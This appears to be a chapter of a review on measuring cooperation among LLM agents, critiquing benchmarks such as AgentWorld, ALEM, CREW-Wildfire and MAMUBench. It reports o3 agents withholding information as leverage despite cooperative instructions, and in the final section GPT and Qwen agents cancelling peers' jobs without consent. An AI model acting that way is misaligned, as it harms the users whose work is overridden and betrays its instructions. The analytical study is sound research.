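One reason to score organisation directly is that success alone doesn't show how a team worked, as the two runs of the repair illustrate. Another is that the ability to organise might carry over to new tasks better than a particular solution does. A third is that some networks can't have a coordinator with a global view, for instance when tools depend on private data. This constraint is part of the motivation for DecArena.

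Agents can show signs of organisation without gaining its benefits. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 0.8B on examples of good routing, and its collaboration score rose from 14.9% to 49.5%, but its success rate fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Dochkina's count of roles rises whenever an agent invents a new title, and Tool-RoCo's SO ratio can reach 100% even if no call succeeds. In Riedl's game, prompts that changed how agents coordinated didn't significantly change how often they won.

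I'd therefore score self-organisation by what it achieves, and use the other measures to explain the result. For example, whether Silo-Bench's agents form a star or a mesh matters only if it affects the answers they reach or the number of messages they send. A self-organised team should face the same task and budget as a single agent and a team with a well-chosen fixed structure. If the team with the fixed structure does better, letting the agents organise themselves hurt performance, however elaborate the structure they created.

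This comparison could still underrate self-organisation if conditions never change, because a designer can tune a fixed structure to a stable task. The ability to reorganise should matter most when an agent drops out or a tool moves. Dochkina removed agents from teams of 32 and found that quality recovered within one iteration, but those teams used a full mesh that the designer had chosen. Cheng and colleagues describe a version of DecArena in which links and tools move between or during tasks, but they report no results for it. Agents that could organise a new search would recover from such moves, but those that had only memorised where the tools were would start to fail.

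## Cooperation over many rounds and hours

On a long job, the agents' own work changes the situation, even if no link breaks and no tool moves. Suppose that in the repair from the first section, Mapper reports that the server calls the field `colour_theme`, but Fixer doesn't make the edit until twenty rounds later. If another agent renames the field on the server in the meantime, Fixer's plan will be out of date and the theme still won't save. The other agent may have promised to leave the field alone until Fixer had finished, but that only helps if it remembers the promise. Early mistakes can also spread. If Mapper misreads the name in round 2, any later code that uses it will be wrong too.

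Better training alone doesn't remove these problems. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that agents on long tasks also have to manage the information they accumulate and track their progress.

### Many rounds and many dependent rounds

A run can last many rounds without testing long-run cooperation. If three agents each label one photograph per round for 100 rounds, an agent that forgot everything after each photograph would do just as well.

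Errors do much more damage when each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose each step of a job succeeds 98% of the time. If 50 steps are independent, the team gets 49 right on average. If any failure ruins every later step, the whole job succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Catching and repairing half of the errors would raise this to about 60%.

The number of rounds is therefore a worse measure of length than the longest chain of actions in which each action depends on the one before. In the divided repair, Debugger reproduces the fault and inspects the request, Fixer makes the edit, and Debugger checks it. This chain has four actions and two handoffs between agents. The chain in the one-agent run is just as long but has no handoffs.

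Long tasks are also hard for agents working alone. *UltraHorizon* tested whether agents could discover hidden rules in runs that averaged more than 60 tool calls, and more than 400 in the heaviest setting. Agents running on leading models scored far below human participants. A low team score on a long task is therefore weak evidence of poor cooperation unless a single agent does better on a task of similar length.

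### AgentWorld: a role-playing game for up to 20 agents

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests long-run cooperation by putting teams of agents in an online role-playing game. Five annotators wrote the 100 main tasks, which each need 3 to 20 agents; 45 of them need three. The annotators also set each agent's role by giving it its own skills, equipment, possessions and starting place.

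The agents can't see one another's observations or past actions, so they have to coordinate through chat. Software handles the details of play, so one call to attack a monster covers walking up to it, fighting it and collecting what it drops. The agents take turns within each round, and each makes exactly one tool call. Sending a message uses up that call, so an agent can't talk and work in the same round.

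In the first task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. A log makes four sticks, and a staff needs five sticks and a bead. The wizard already has the bead. The natural solution is for the lumberjack to pass logs to the woodworker, who makes the sticks and passes them to the wizard. A program then checks whether the staff exists.

| Model | Tasks completed | Checkpoints reached | Messages per task |
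|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 71.5% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 62.7% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 62.6% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 43.5% | 7.5 |

None of the four models was among the strongest available by December 2026, so the best score of 52.0% is weak evidence of the limits of current agents.

GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages but came third. In its failed tasks, 26% of its actions were messages, each of which took the place of another action. DeepSeek communicated too late, sending its first message in round 5 on average, while the other models sent theirs in round 1 or 2.

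Shu and colleagues sorted 61 communication errors made by Gemini 3 Flash into six types. The most common type, with 23 cases (37.7%), was stale or redundant messages, such as asking about the sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. In another seven cases, an agent declared the job finished too early.

### How long the tasks really are

AgentWorld's abstract describes tasks that span more than 50 rounds, but the tasks' budgets range from 25 to 55 rounds and average 38. A team can also finish well before its budget runs out. The staff task has a budget of 25 rounds, but a team that made no mistakes could probably finish it in about four. The six successful runs that the paper illustrates ended after 6 to 15 rounds, including a trading task that 20 agents finished in six.

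Shu and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting the budget to 10 rounds on a subset of 35 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash then completed 13 tasks (37.1%), down from 19 (54.3%). The researchers conclude that the long horizon is an essential part of the benchmark, which is fair for the six tasks lost. But the team still completed 13 tasks within 10 rounds, the length of a Tool-RoCo episode, so most of its successes are weak evidence about cooperation over long periods.

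### Causal Collaboration Effectiveness

A team can complete a task even if most of its members do nothing useful. To detect this, Shu and colleagues introduced Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), the share of all actions that lie on a causal path to success:

$$\mathrm{CCE}=\frac{|\mathcal C|}{|\mathcal T|}$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the set of all actions in the run, including messages, and $\mathcal C$ is the set of actions that contributed to the goal. To build $\mathcal C$, GPT-4.1 first picks out the actions that directly achieved the goal, such as making the staff. It then goes through the rounds from last to first and adds any action that enabled one already in the set. For example, it might add the transfer of the sticks, then the making of the sticks, then the transfer of the logs. In one run of the staff task, 12 of the 27 actions contributed, so CCE was 12/27 = 44.4%.

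A low CCE doesn't necessarily mean that agents wasted effort, because some actions are unavoidable waits. Suppose the three agents in the repair each had to make one call per round, as in AgentWorld. The divided run would take four rounds and 12 calls, six for the repair and six for waiting. Its CCE would be 50%, unless the judge counted some of the waits as helpful. The one-agent run would take six rounds and 18 calls, so its CCE would be 33%.

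CCE ranks these two runs sensibly, but even the divided run can't reach 100%, because Fixer has to wait for the reports and the others have to wait for Fixer. Tasks with long chains of dependent work tend to involve more waiting, which lowers the highest possible CCE, so it is safer to compare two teams' CCE on the same task than one team's CCE on two different tasks.

The same backward search could measure how long a task really is. It links each contributing action to the later ones it enabled, so researchers could report the longest chain in each successful run and how often that chain passed from one agent to another. The paper reports only the share of actions that contributed.

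### How far people agree with the judge

Shu and colleagues had one person label 84 actions from 11 tasks as contributing or not. The person agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 (82%). Some of this agreement would arise by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.64, which implies that chance would have produced agreement about half the time: (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with each other about as closely as GPT-4.1 and the person did, with a kappa of 0.66 over 7,298 decisions.

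This supports the individual judgements reasonably well, although the sample is small and had only one human annotator. Shu and colleagues also instruct GPT-4.1 to include any action that was "even somewhat helpful", so they suggest reading CCE as an upper bound on the share of useful actions. That reading works for a successful run but not for their headline averages, because they set CCE to zero for every failed task.

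### Why counting failures as zero is a problem

Gemini 3 Flash had an average CCE of 0.320, and DeepSeek had 0.125. These averages are low mostly because the teams failed so often. When Gemini's teams succeeded, about 61% of their actions contributed. The paper, however, takes the averages to mean that less than a third of the Gemini agents' actions contributed to success, and that DeepSeek's agents wasted nearly 88% of theirs.

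The teams also made progress on tasks they failed. Gemini's teams completed 52% of the tasks and reached 71.5% of the checkpoints on average, so they must have reached about 41% of the checkpoints in the tasks they failed. CCE excludes this partial progress, so a team that collects 11 of 12 required items gets the same CCE as one that never moves.

The average CCE is the success rate multiplied by the average CCE of the successful runs. This also makes the measure look more reliable than it is. Shu and colleagues recalculated CCE with three judges and found the same ranking of the four models each time. But the success rates, which don't depend on the judge, already put the models in that order. Dividing each average by the model's success rate gives the CCE of successful runs alone:

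| Model | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The ranking now depends heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes first when GPT-4.1 is the judge but third when Claude Sonnet 4 is. DeepSeek comes last under Claude Sonnet 4 and first under Llama 4 Maverick. The paper's claim that Claude Haiku 4.5 wastes the fewest actions when it succeeds therefore holds for only one of the three judges.

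The models also succeeded on different tasks, and a weak model's successes may come mainly from easy tasks. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that all the models completed and report the success rate separately.

### Which baselines are comparable

Shu and colleagues also compared Gemini 3 Flash's ordinary teams with several alternatives. They don't state how many tasks they used in these comparisons, but the percentages look consistent with about 35. The last column gives the counts that best fit the percentages.

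| Set-up | Success rate | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions, with no language model | 5.7% | 2 of 35 |
| No communication, but a shared plan written by people | 17.6% | 6 of 34 |
| No communication | 22.9% | 8 of 35 |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% | 10 of 35 |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% | 52 of 100 |
| Oracle: one agent sees every message and coordinates | 60.0% | 21 of 35 |

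If this is right, the ordinary team's score should come from the same 35 tasks. On the ten-round test's 35-task subset, the ordinary team scored 54.3%, or 19 tasks, in each of three runs, so 54.3% is a better comparison than 52.0%. But the two groups of 35 tasks may not be the same. The ordinary team averaged about 19 rounds in the test's full-length condition, while the baselines averaged 25 to 34.

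Using 19 of 35, the oracle's lead is two tasks instead of eight points. That difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that better communication would help. The evidence that having some communication helps is much stronger, since teams without it completed 8 tasks instead of 19.

The single agent completed 10. Part of this sizeable gap may come from the single agent having fewer actions. In a 38-round task, a team of three can make 114 calls and a single agent only 38, and the paper doesn't mention giving the single agent more rounds.

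The shared plan is the most interesting baseline for long tasks because it did slightly worse than no plan. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents without communication couldn't check on their teammates or repair the plan when it broke, so they got stuck waiting for steps that never happened. This is a plausible example of a plan becoming outdated, but the difference is only about two tasks. Giving the same plan to a team that can talk would show whether the plan itself was harmful or the agents just had no way to revise it.

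### ALEM: coordination with different time gaps

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game with a limit of 10,000 steps. Three agents (a warrior, a forager and a miner) explore nine levels, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Agents can attempt most work outside their role but often fail, and in the Hard version these attempts succeed only 10% of the time.

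ALEM separates kinds of cooperation by the time between one agent's action and the action that depends on it:

- Synchronous: the agents must act on the same target in the same step, such as mining one block together.
- Handover: one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a short window, which is 3 to 6 steps in the Hard version.
- Long-range: one agent's work makes another's possible much later. For example, wood that one agent gathers becomes the pickaxe that another uses to mine stone.

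The targets for joint work change every episode, so agents can't memorise where they need to cooperate. Each achievement earns a reward only once per episode. ALEM reports the rewards for ordinary achievements and for coordination separately, each as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows results for the Hard version.

| Team | Ordinary achievements | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
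| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Hand-written program that sees everything | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Three of the researchers | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

The reinforcement-learning agents are neural networks that learned this game by trial and error over a billion steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them without practice, although its prompt included the rules.

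Nobody came near 100%. The three researchers reached 22.1% in their single Hard session, so the models' average of about 6% is more than a quarter of the human score. The humans stopped after 455 steps, while Gemini's ten Hard episodes averaged about 1,100 steps each, based on 34,080 records of agents' turns. Gemini took more than twice as many steps as the humans, so a lack of time can't explain its lower score.

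The language models' average total was also about 6% in the Easy and Medium versions, because most of them didn't get far enough for the harder rules to matter. The reinforcement-learning agents fell from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard, so the difficulty setting affects teams that can already do the basics.

GPT-5.4 did well on ordinary achievements but poorly on coordination. Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, scored 9.5% on coordination, more than twice GPT-5.4's score. Yet GPT-5.4's agents gave one another materials more often than any other model's agents did, so counting helpful acts would have made its teams look the most cooperative.

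Building was the hardest part for nearly every team. To build a shelter or forge, agents must gather materials, meet at the site and often build in the same step. Gemini earned 7% of the available reward for construction, no other language model earned more than 2%, and the reinforcement-learning agents earned nothing. These construction scores are the best evidence in ALEM about long chains of dependent work, because a team can complete many handovers without planning more than a few steps ahead.

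Tessera and colleagues also tried to measure how much difficulty teamwork adds. Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8% of the ordinary rewards when it played alone and 7.3% in a Hard team. In another experiment on the same Hard version, Gemma teams earned 10.1% when their prompts left out the coordination rules and cues. Adding these lowered the ordinary score to 7.3% and raised the coordination score from 0.7% to 8.8%. About half of the drop from solo play may therefore come from agents choosing to spend time on joint tasks that the ordinary score doesn't count.

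Mixing models made coordination worse. Six teams of different models averaged 3.3 points lower on coordination than the same models playing with copies of themselves, but 1.1 points higher on ordinary achievements.

### Whether agents keep track of promises

Each ALEM agent starts every step with a new prompt, which contains its last eight observations and actions, recent messages and a private notepad, but not its earlier reasoning. To remember a promise for longer than eight steps, an agent has to record it in the notepad.

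Agents seldom mentioned their teammates' commitments in their notes. Tessera and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label text from 2,396 turns by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a teammate's commitment in 21.9% of its reasoning but only 3.5% of its notes. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 18.3% and 1.9%.

This may not always be a mistake. Many promises concern the next few steps, which the recent messages cover. Commitments also had the least reliable labels in the study, with a kappa of 0.66 when the same model labelled the text twice. A more direct test would be to find promises that came due more than eight steps later and count how many the agents kept.

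Gemini used its notes mainly for its own plans. In one episode, its warrior planned to finish a handover in step 9, walk west in step 10 and give wood to a teammate in step 11, because it expected the teammate to ask for wood in step 10. Step-by-step plans like this appeared in 68.7% of Gemini's notes and 32.5% of Gemma's. Removing the notepad lowered Gemini's coordination score from 17.5% to 13.1% but barely changed Gemma's, which fits the idea that notes help when agents use them to plan.

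Communication mattered more. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell to 5.3% and Gemma's fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their scores for ordinary achievements changed much less. In ALEM, an agent can send a message and act in the same step, whereas in AgentWorld, sending a message uses up a turn. Results from one benchmark about how much agents should communicate may therefore not apply to the other.

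### CREW-Wildfire: plans that outlast the situation

*CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) tested four published team designs on simulated firefighting, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The teams include firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters, each with different abilities. The fire spreads even if the agents do nothing, so plans become outdated.

The teams did well on static tasks. For example, all four designs cut most of the required trees. But on two fire-fighting levels they did worse than a baseline in which no agent moved. A team loses one point for each burnt tree and 20 for each lost agent. On a level with eight firefighters and a fire at a known location, the teams scored between −593 and −636, while the baseline scored −520. The gap is equivalent to losing four to six firefighters and saving no trees.

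Hyun and colleagues observed that teams often confirmed their early decisions instead of changing them. When the fire crossed a line meant to contain it, most agents carried on with the old plan, and the fire often destroyed them.

These observations are better evidence than the benchmark's plan-adaptation score, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.24. That score averages the results from every level that the researchers think requires adaptation, so poor navigation also lowers it. It can also reward doing nothing. On the level with eight firefighters, a team that stood still would score 0.31, compared with 0.17 for CAMON, the best of the four designs.

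### Twelve hours of building a game

Anthropic's game-building test from August 2026 ran for twelve hours, longer than any of these, but *Emergence World* (2026) considers weeks or months relevant for deployed agents. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents worked on a shared code repository, as described in the first section. Anthropic used two measures to compare how the agents worked together.

One was the share of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end, and the other was code sharing. If agent $i$ wrote a fraction $w_{if}$ of file $f$, its score is

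$$\text{Sharing}_i=\frac{\sum_f w_{if}(1-w_{if})}{\sum_f w_{if}}$$

Agent $i$'s score is the average share of each file that other agents wrote, weighted by the share agent $i$ wrote. An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores (1×0 + 0.2×0.8)/1.2 = 0.13. If two agents write half of every file, both score 0.5. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm.

Either measure can mislead on its own. Agents can merge nearly everything by keeping to their own files, as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely did. In the extreme case, 80 agents that never used one another's work would be doing 80 separate twelve-hour jobs. High code sharing isn't necessarily good, because two agents that keep overwriting each other's work can score the same as two that improve it.

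Looking at both measures together rules out some of these cases, and only Sonnet 5 scored relatively high on both. But neither measure shows whether the merged code works, or whether a feature added in the second hour still works after another agent changes the code in the ninth.

Anthropic also varied how much organisation the prompt provided, but this made little difference. The basic prompt told agents to form teams and work together. Another listed the kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The last made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

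This is some evidence that describing an organisation in a prompt isn't enough to create one. But all the games were so bad that comparing their quality could hardly have revealed a benefit from better organisation. The published figures for merging and code sharing also average the three prompts together, so they don't show how small the difference between prompts was. A simpler project that some swarms could finish would be a better test of the prompts.

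In an early version of the test, 30 agents running on the same model came online together, and 18 of them began by each creating a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". This was a sensible first move, but they made it without checking what the others were doing. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for collaborative coding, likewise found that agents rarely divided up roles and resources or negotiated with one another.

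An evaluator could measure whether cooperation lasts by running the merged game every hour and checking that earlier features still work. Recording which features depend on code by more than one agent would also help. A swarm that kept those shared features working for twelve hours would have cooperated over a long period, whatever its merge rate.

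## Telling cooperation apart from individual ability

When a shared feature of the game breaks in the ninth hour, the agents may have lacked the ability to write it properly, been unwilling to help one another, or coordinated badly. The same causes could explain a failed repair. If Fixer doesn't know in time that the server calls the field `colour_theme`, Mapper may have failed to find the name, found it but withheld it, or sent it after Fixer had made the edit. The final check fails in all three cases, so AgentWorld's CCE would be zero because it gives failed runs no credit.

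Researchers separate cooperation from individual ability by changing one part of the team at a time. For example, they can let software answer every request, test a model alone and then with a partner, or swap the partner for a different model.

### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which agents have no selfish reason to refuse help. Ten agents running on the same model play for 20 rounds. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. An agent always has two tasks, each of which needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send as much as they like, and they keep a copy of any piece they send.

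An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits. Agents neither earn nor lose money by sending information, but they all have instructions to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. The ceiling is 204 tasks, which is how many a simple program completes by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it is finished.

Four measures help explain why a team falls short. Suppose four agents make 20 requests and their teammates truthfully answer 15. The agents gather everything they need for ten tasks but submit only eight. One agent submits four, two submit two each, and the fourth submits none.

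| Measure | In the example | Fault it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15/20 = 75% | Agents don't answer requests |
| Pipeline efficiency | 8/10 = 80% | Agents don't submit tasks that are ready |
| Messages per task | (20 + 15)/8 = 4.4 | Agents need many messages to finish anything |
| Gini coefficient | 0.375 | A few agents finish most of the tasks |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality:

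$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2N^2\bar x}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of tasks agent $i$ submits, $\bar x$ is the average and $N$ is the number of agents. In the example, the value is 24/(2 × 16 × 2) = 0.375. It is 0 when all agents submit the same number of tasks.

Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times:

| Model | Tasks, as a share of the ceiling | Response rate | Pipeline efficiency | Messages per task | Gini |
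|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% | 3.1 | 0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 3.5 | 0.078 |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 4.4 | 0.075 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% | 10.3 | 0.110 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% | 10.6 | 0.133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 5.0 | 0.217 |
| o3 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% | 29.0 | 0.206 |
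| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% | 24.0 | 0.443 |

A response rate above 100% means agents also sent information nobody had asked for. GPT-5 mini submitted nearly all the tasks it could but answered fewer than half of the requests it received, which suggests a problem with helping other agents. GPT-4.1 mini had the opposite pattern.

These measures don't isolate the faults completely. o3 answered a larger share of requests than DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5 mini but finished fewer than half as many tasks as either. If an agent asks three holders for the same piece and one replies, the response rate is 33%, even though the agent got what it needed. Pipeline efficiency should depend only on whether agents submit finished work, but o3's rose from 44.6% to 100% when software answered all requests. Fewer messages aren't always better either, since the program that sets the ceiling uses 7.7 per task,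 more than twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Yadav and colleagues also report that pipeline efficiency fell from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini and from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when they doubled the team to 20 agents. Most of this drop comes from a change of formula. The figures for 20 agents equal the number of finished tasks divided by 400, which is roughly the most a team of that size can finish. The same calculation for ten agents gives 51.4% for o3-mini and 80.5% for Gemini, so the real declines were only about 5 and 7 percentage points.

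### Letting software do half the communicating

A more direct test automates one side of the exchange. When software answers every request, agents can fail only by requesting the wrong pieces or not submitting their tasks. In the other version, software makes all the requests, and agents decide whether to answer them and must still submit their tasks. Yadav and colleagues also tried adding a three-step procedure to the instructions (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) and paying the sender $1,000 for each piece. The table shows finished tasks as a share of the ceiling.

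| Model | Ordinary game | Software answers | Software requests | Written procedure | Payment for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% | 69% | 62% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% | 63% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 75% | 70% | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 95% | 19% | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 26% | 86% | 37% | 33% |
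| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 14% | 30% | 10% | 7% |

The clearest case of unwillingness is o3. Its agents did nearly perfectly when software answered for them, and a small payment for sending information almost tripled their output. They wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of their private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The sample reply in the prompt puts these notes after the actions, so some may be justifications for actions already chosen.

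Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. Its agents usually helped when software made the requests, but did badly when they had to make their own.

The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues attribute its 17% to withholding or delay, but its agents answered 76.5% of requests in that test and left 39% of their ready tasks unsubmitted. They also answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game and almost never wrote about withholding. Having software ask every holder for every missing piece may have overloaded the agents with requests, in which case the test partly measures how well they handle many requests at once.

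Knowing which remedy helps a model doesn't reliably show why it fails either. According to Yadav and colleagues, written procedures help models that lack competence, and payments help models that don't cooperate. But GPT-5 mini, which they class as uncooperative, gained more from the procedure than from payments. The procedure may have helped because one of its steps tells agents to send what others request.

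Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation. Across the eight models, game results had a correlation of 0.16 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The contrast between o3 and the weaker o3-mini is better evidence that a more capable model can make a worse teammate.

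### Alone, with a copy and with a different model

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) measured how much of its ability a model keeps when it has to work with a partner. They tested 32 models on 6×6 mazes. Each model first worked alone with the full map, then alone with two partial maps that each hid about half the cells but together showed everything. Finally, two agents each received one of the partial maps and had to agree on every move. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns, and GPT-4.1 extracted the agreed route from their conversation.

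The second solo test matters most for the comparison, because it separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with someone else. The score is

$$\text{Weighted outcome}=\frac{a-b}{a}$$

where $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and $b$ is the distance left from the last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, the score is 0.75. A pair that ends up farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

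About half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two maps. Nearly all of them did even worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Both o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone, but a pair of o3 agents scored 0.88 and a pair of GPT-4.1 mini agents only 0.39.

Their opening messages help explain the difference. In the published example, o3 listed every cell it could see, stated its coordinate system and asked about specific hidden cells, while GPT-4.1 mini described only the squares around the start. In another conversation, two Grok 3 agents misunderstood each other because one wrote coordinates row first and the other wrote them column first. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which read the same in either order, so neither agent noticed the mismatch at first.

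The need to cooperate may not explain the whole drop. A lone agent plans the whole route and can review it before submitting, whereas a pair makes each move as soon as both agents agree. Davidson and colleagues could test how much this matters by making a lone agent with both maps commit to one move at a time.

The next table shows the scores for pairs drawn from four models.

| Starts the conversation | With Grok 3 mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
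|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Which model starts can matter a lot. Together, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.86 when Gemini started and 0.68 when Claude did. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 partly copied its vague style and planned only a step or two ahead.

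Davidson and colleagues used this effect to help weak models. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two GPT-4.1 mini agents, although o3 had seen only half the map. Replacing one of the weak agents with o3 later in the conversation helped less.

### Why identical teammates are a weak test

In Davidson and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 did worst of the four models when paired with a copy of itself, but about as well as Grok 3 mini when another model started the conversation. Its weakness was in opening the conversation, and a test that uses only identical pairs can't distinguish that from a general inability to cooperate.

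Copies of the same model may also understand each other too easily. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower in identical pairs than in mixed ones, so if half of mixed pairs disagreed at some point, about 38% of identical pairs would. Shared conventions could explain this, but so could shared mistakes, since two agents that misread a map in the same way won't disagree about it.

In other tasks, copies of a model make worse teammates because they behave alike. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They all began checking for openings many times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents with different habits might not have flooded the system at the same moment.

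In Yadav and colleagues' game, too, each o3 agent played only with other o3 agents. It may have withheld information because its teammates did. Placing one o3 agent among nine Gemini 2.5 Pro agents would show whether it shares information with teammates that share theirs.

### When a leader helps

A team can also have capable, willing agents and still lose time coordinating them. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) examines this in a survival game where agents collect resources and make tools. The more valuable resources require better tools and several agents in the right place at the same time. The paper compares agents that couldn't send messages with teams in which a leader coordinated the others. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over five runs.

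| Team | No messages | With a leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-5.4 agents | 809.0 ± 405.8 | 266.8 ± 174.1 |
| 6 GPT-5.4 agents | 691.4 ± 303.5 | 230.4 ± 167.0 |
| 3 GPT-5.4 mini agents | 146.8 ± 141.6 | 39.4 ± 24.3 |
| 6 GPT-5.4 mini agents | 86.8 ± 34.5 | 141.8 ± 89.2 |
| 3 Llama 4 Scout agents | 30.4 ± 8.0 | 24.0 ± 6.6 |
| 6 Llama 4 Scout agents | 32.6 ± 8.0 | 50.8 ± 6.5 |

Adding a leader raised the weaker six-agent team's score from 86.8 to 141.8 but lowered the stronger three-agent team's score from 809.0 to 266.8. The paper concludes that central communication can help weak models but only slows down strong ones. However, the two teams differ in size as well as in model. A leader also lowered the score of three GPT-5.4 mini agents, so the weaker models benefited only in the larger team.

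The gain for six GPT-5.4 mini agents could easily be due to chance, given how much the runs varied. The smaller gain for six Llama agents is more convincing because their scores varied much less. GPT-5.4's losses are also fairly convincing, since its score fell by two thirds at both team sizes.

Each run had a limit on real time as well as on steps, so talking left less time to act. With a leader, the three GPT-5.4 agents averaged 68 steps instead of 100. They achieved much less, but made fewer of the mistakes that coordination should prevent, including a drop from 0.24 to 0.11 in the shortfall in meeting prerequisites, such as having the right tool. The team with a leader would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark that measured only how well agents met the requirements for working together.

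### Agents that serve different people

The agents discussed so far had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same limited resource. Their benchmark, MAMUBench, covers a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. They also tested a queue for merging code before a deadline.

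The researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves everybody, with a team of agents that can message each other. A current model can handle each request, so the coordinator's lead should mainly reflect the difficulty of working through separate agents. Results are shares of the best possible outcome, except in the clinic, where success means booking the urgent patient in time and finding a new slot for the patient who had to move.

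| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts arrive in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts arrive over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

On the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own, which improved the results at every team size. When they also instructed the lead to rank jobs by value, the team beat the coordinator at four and eight users, but not at 16.

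The scores don't measure how agents treated their peers. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank their peers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so ranking models by total value would reward conduct that most users would object to.

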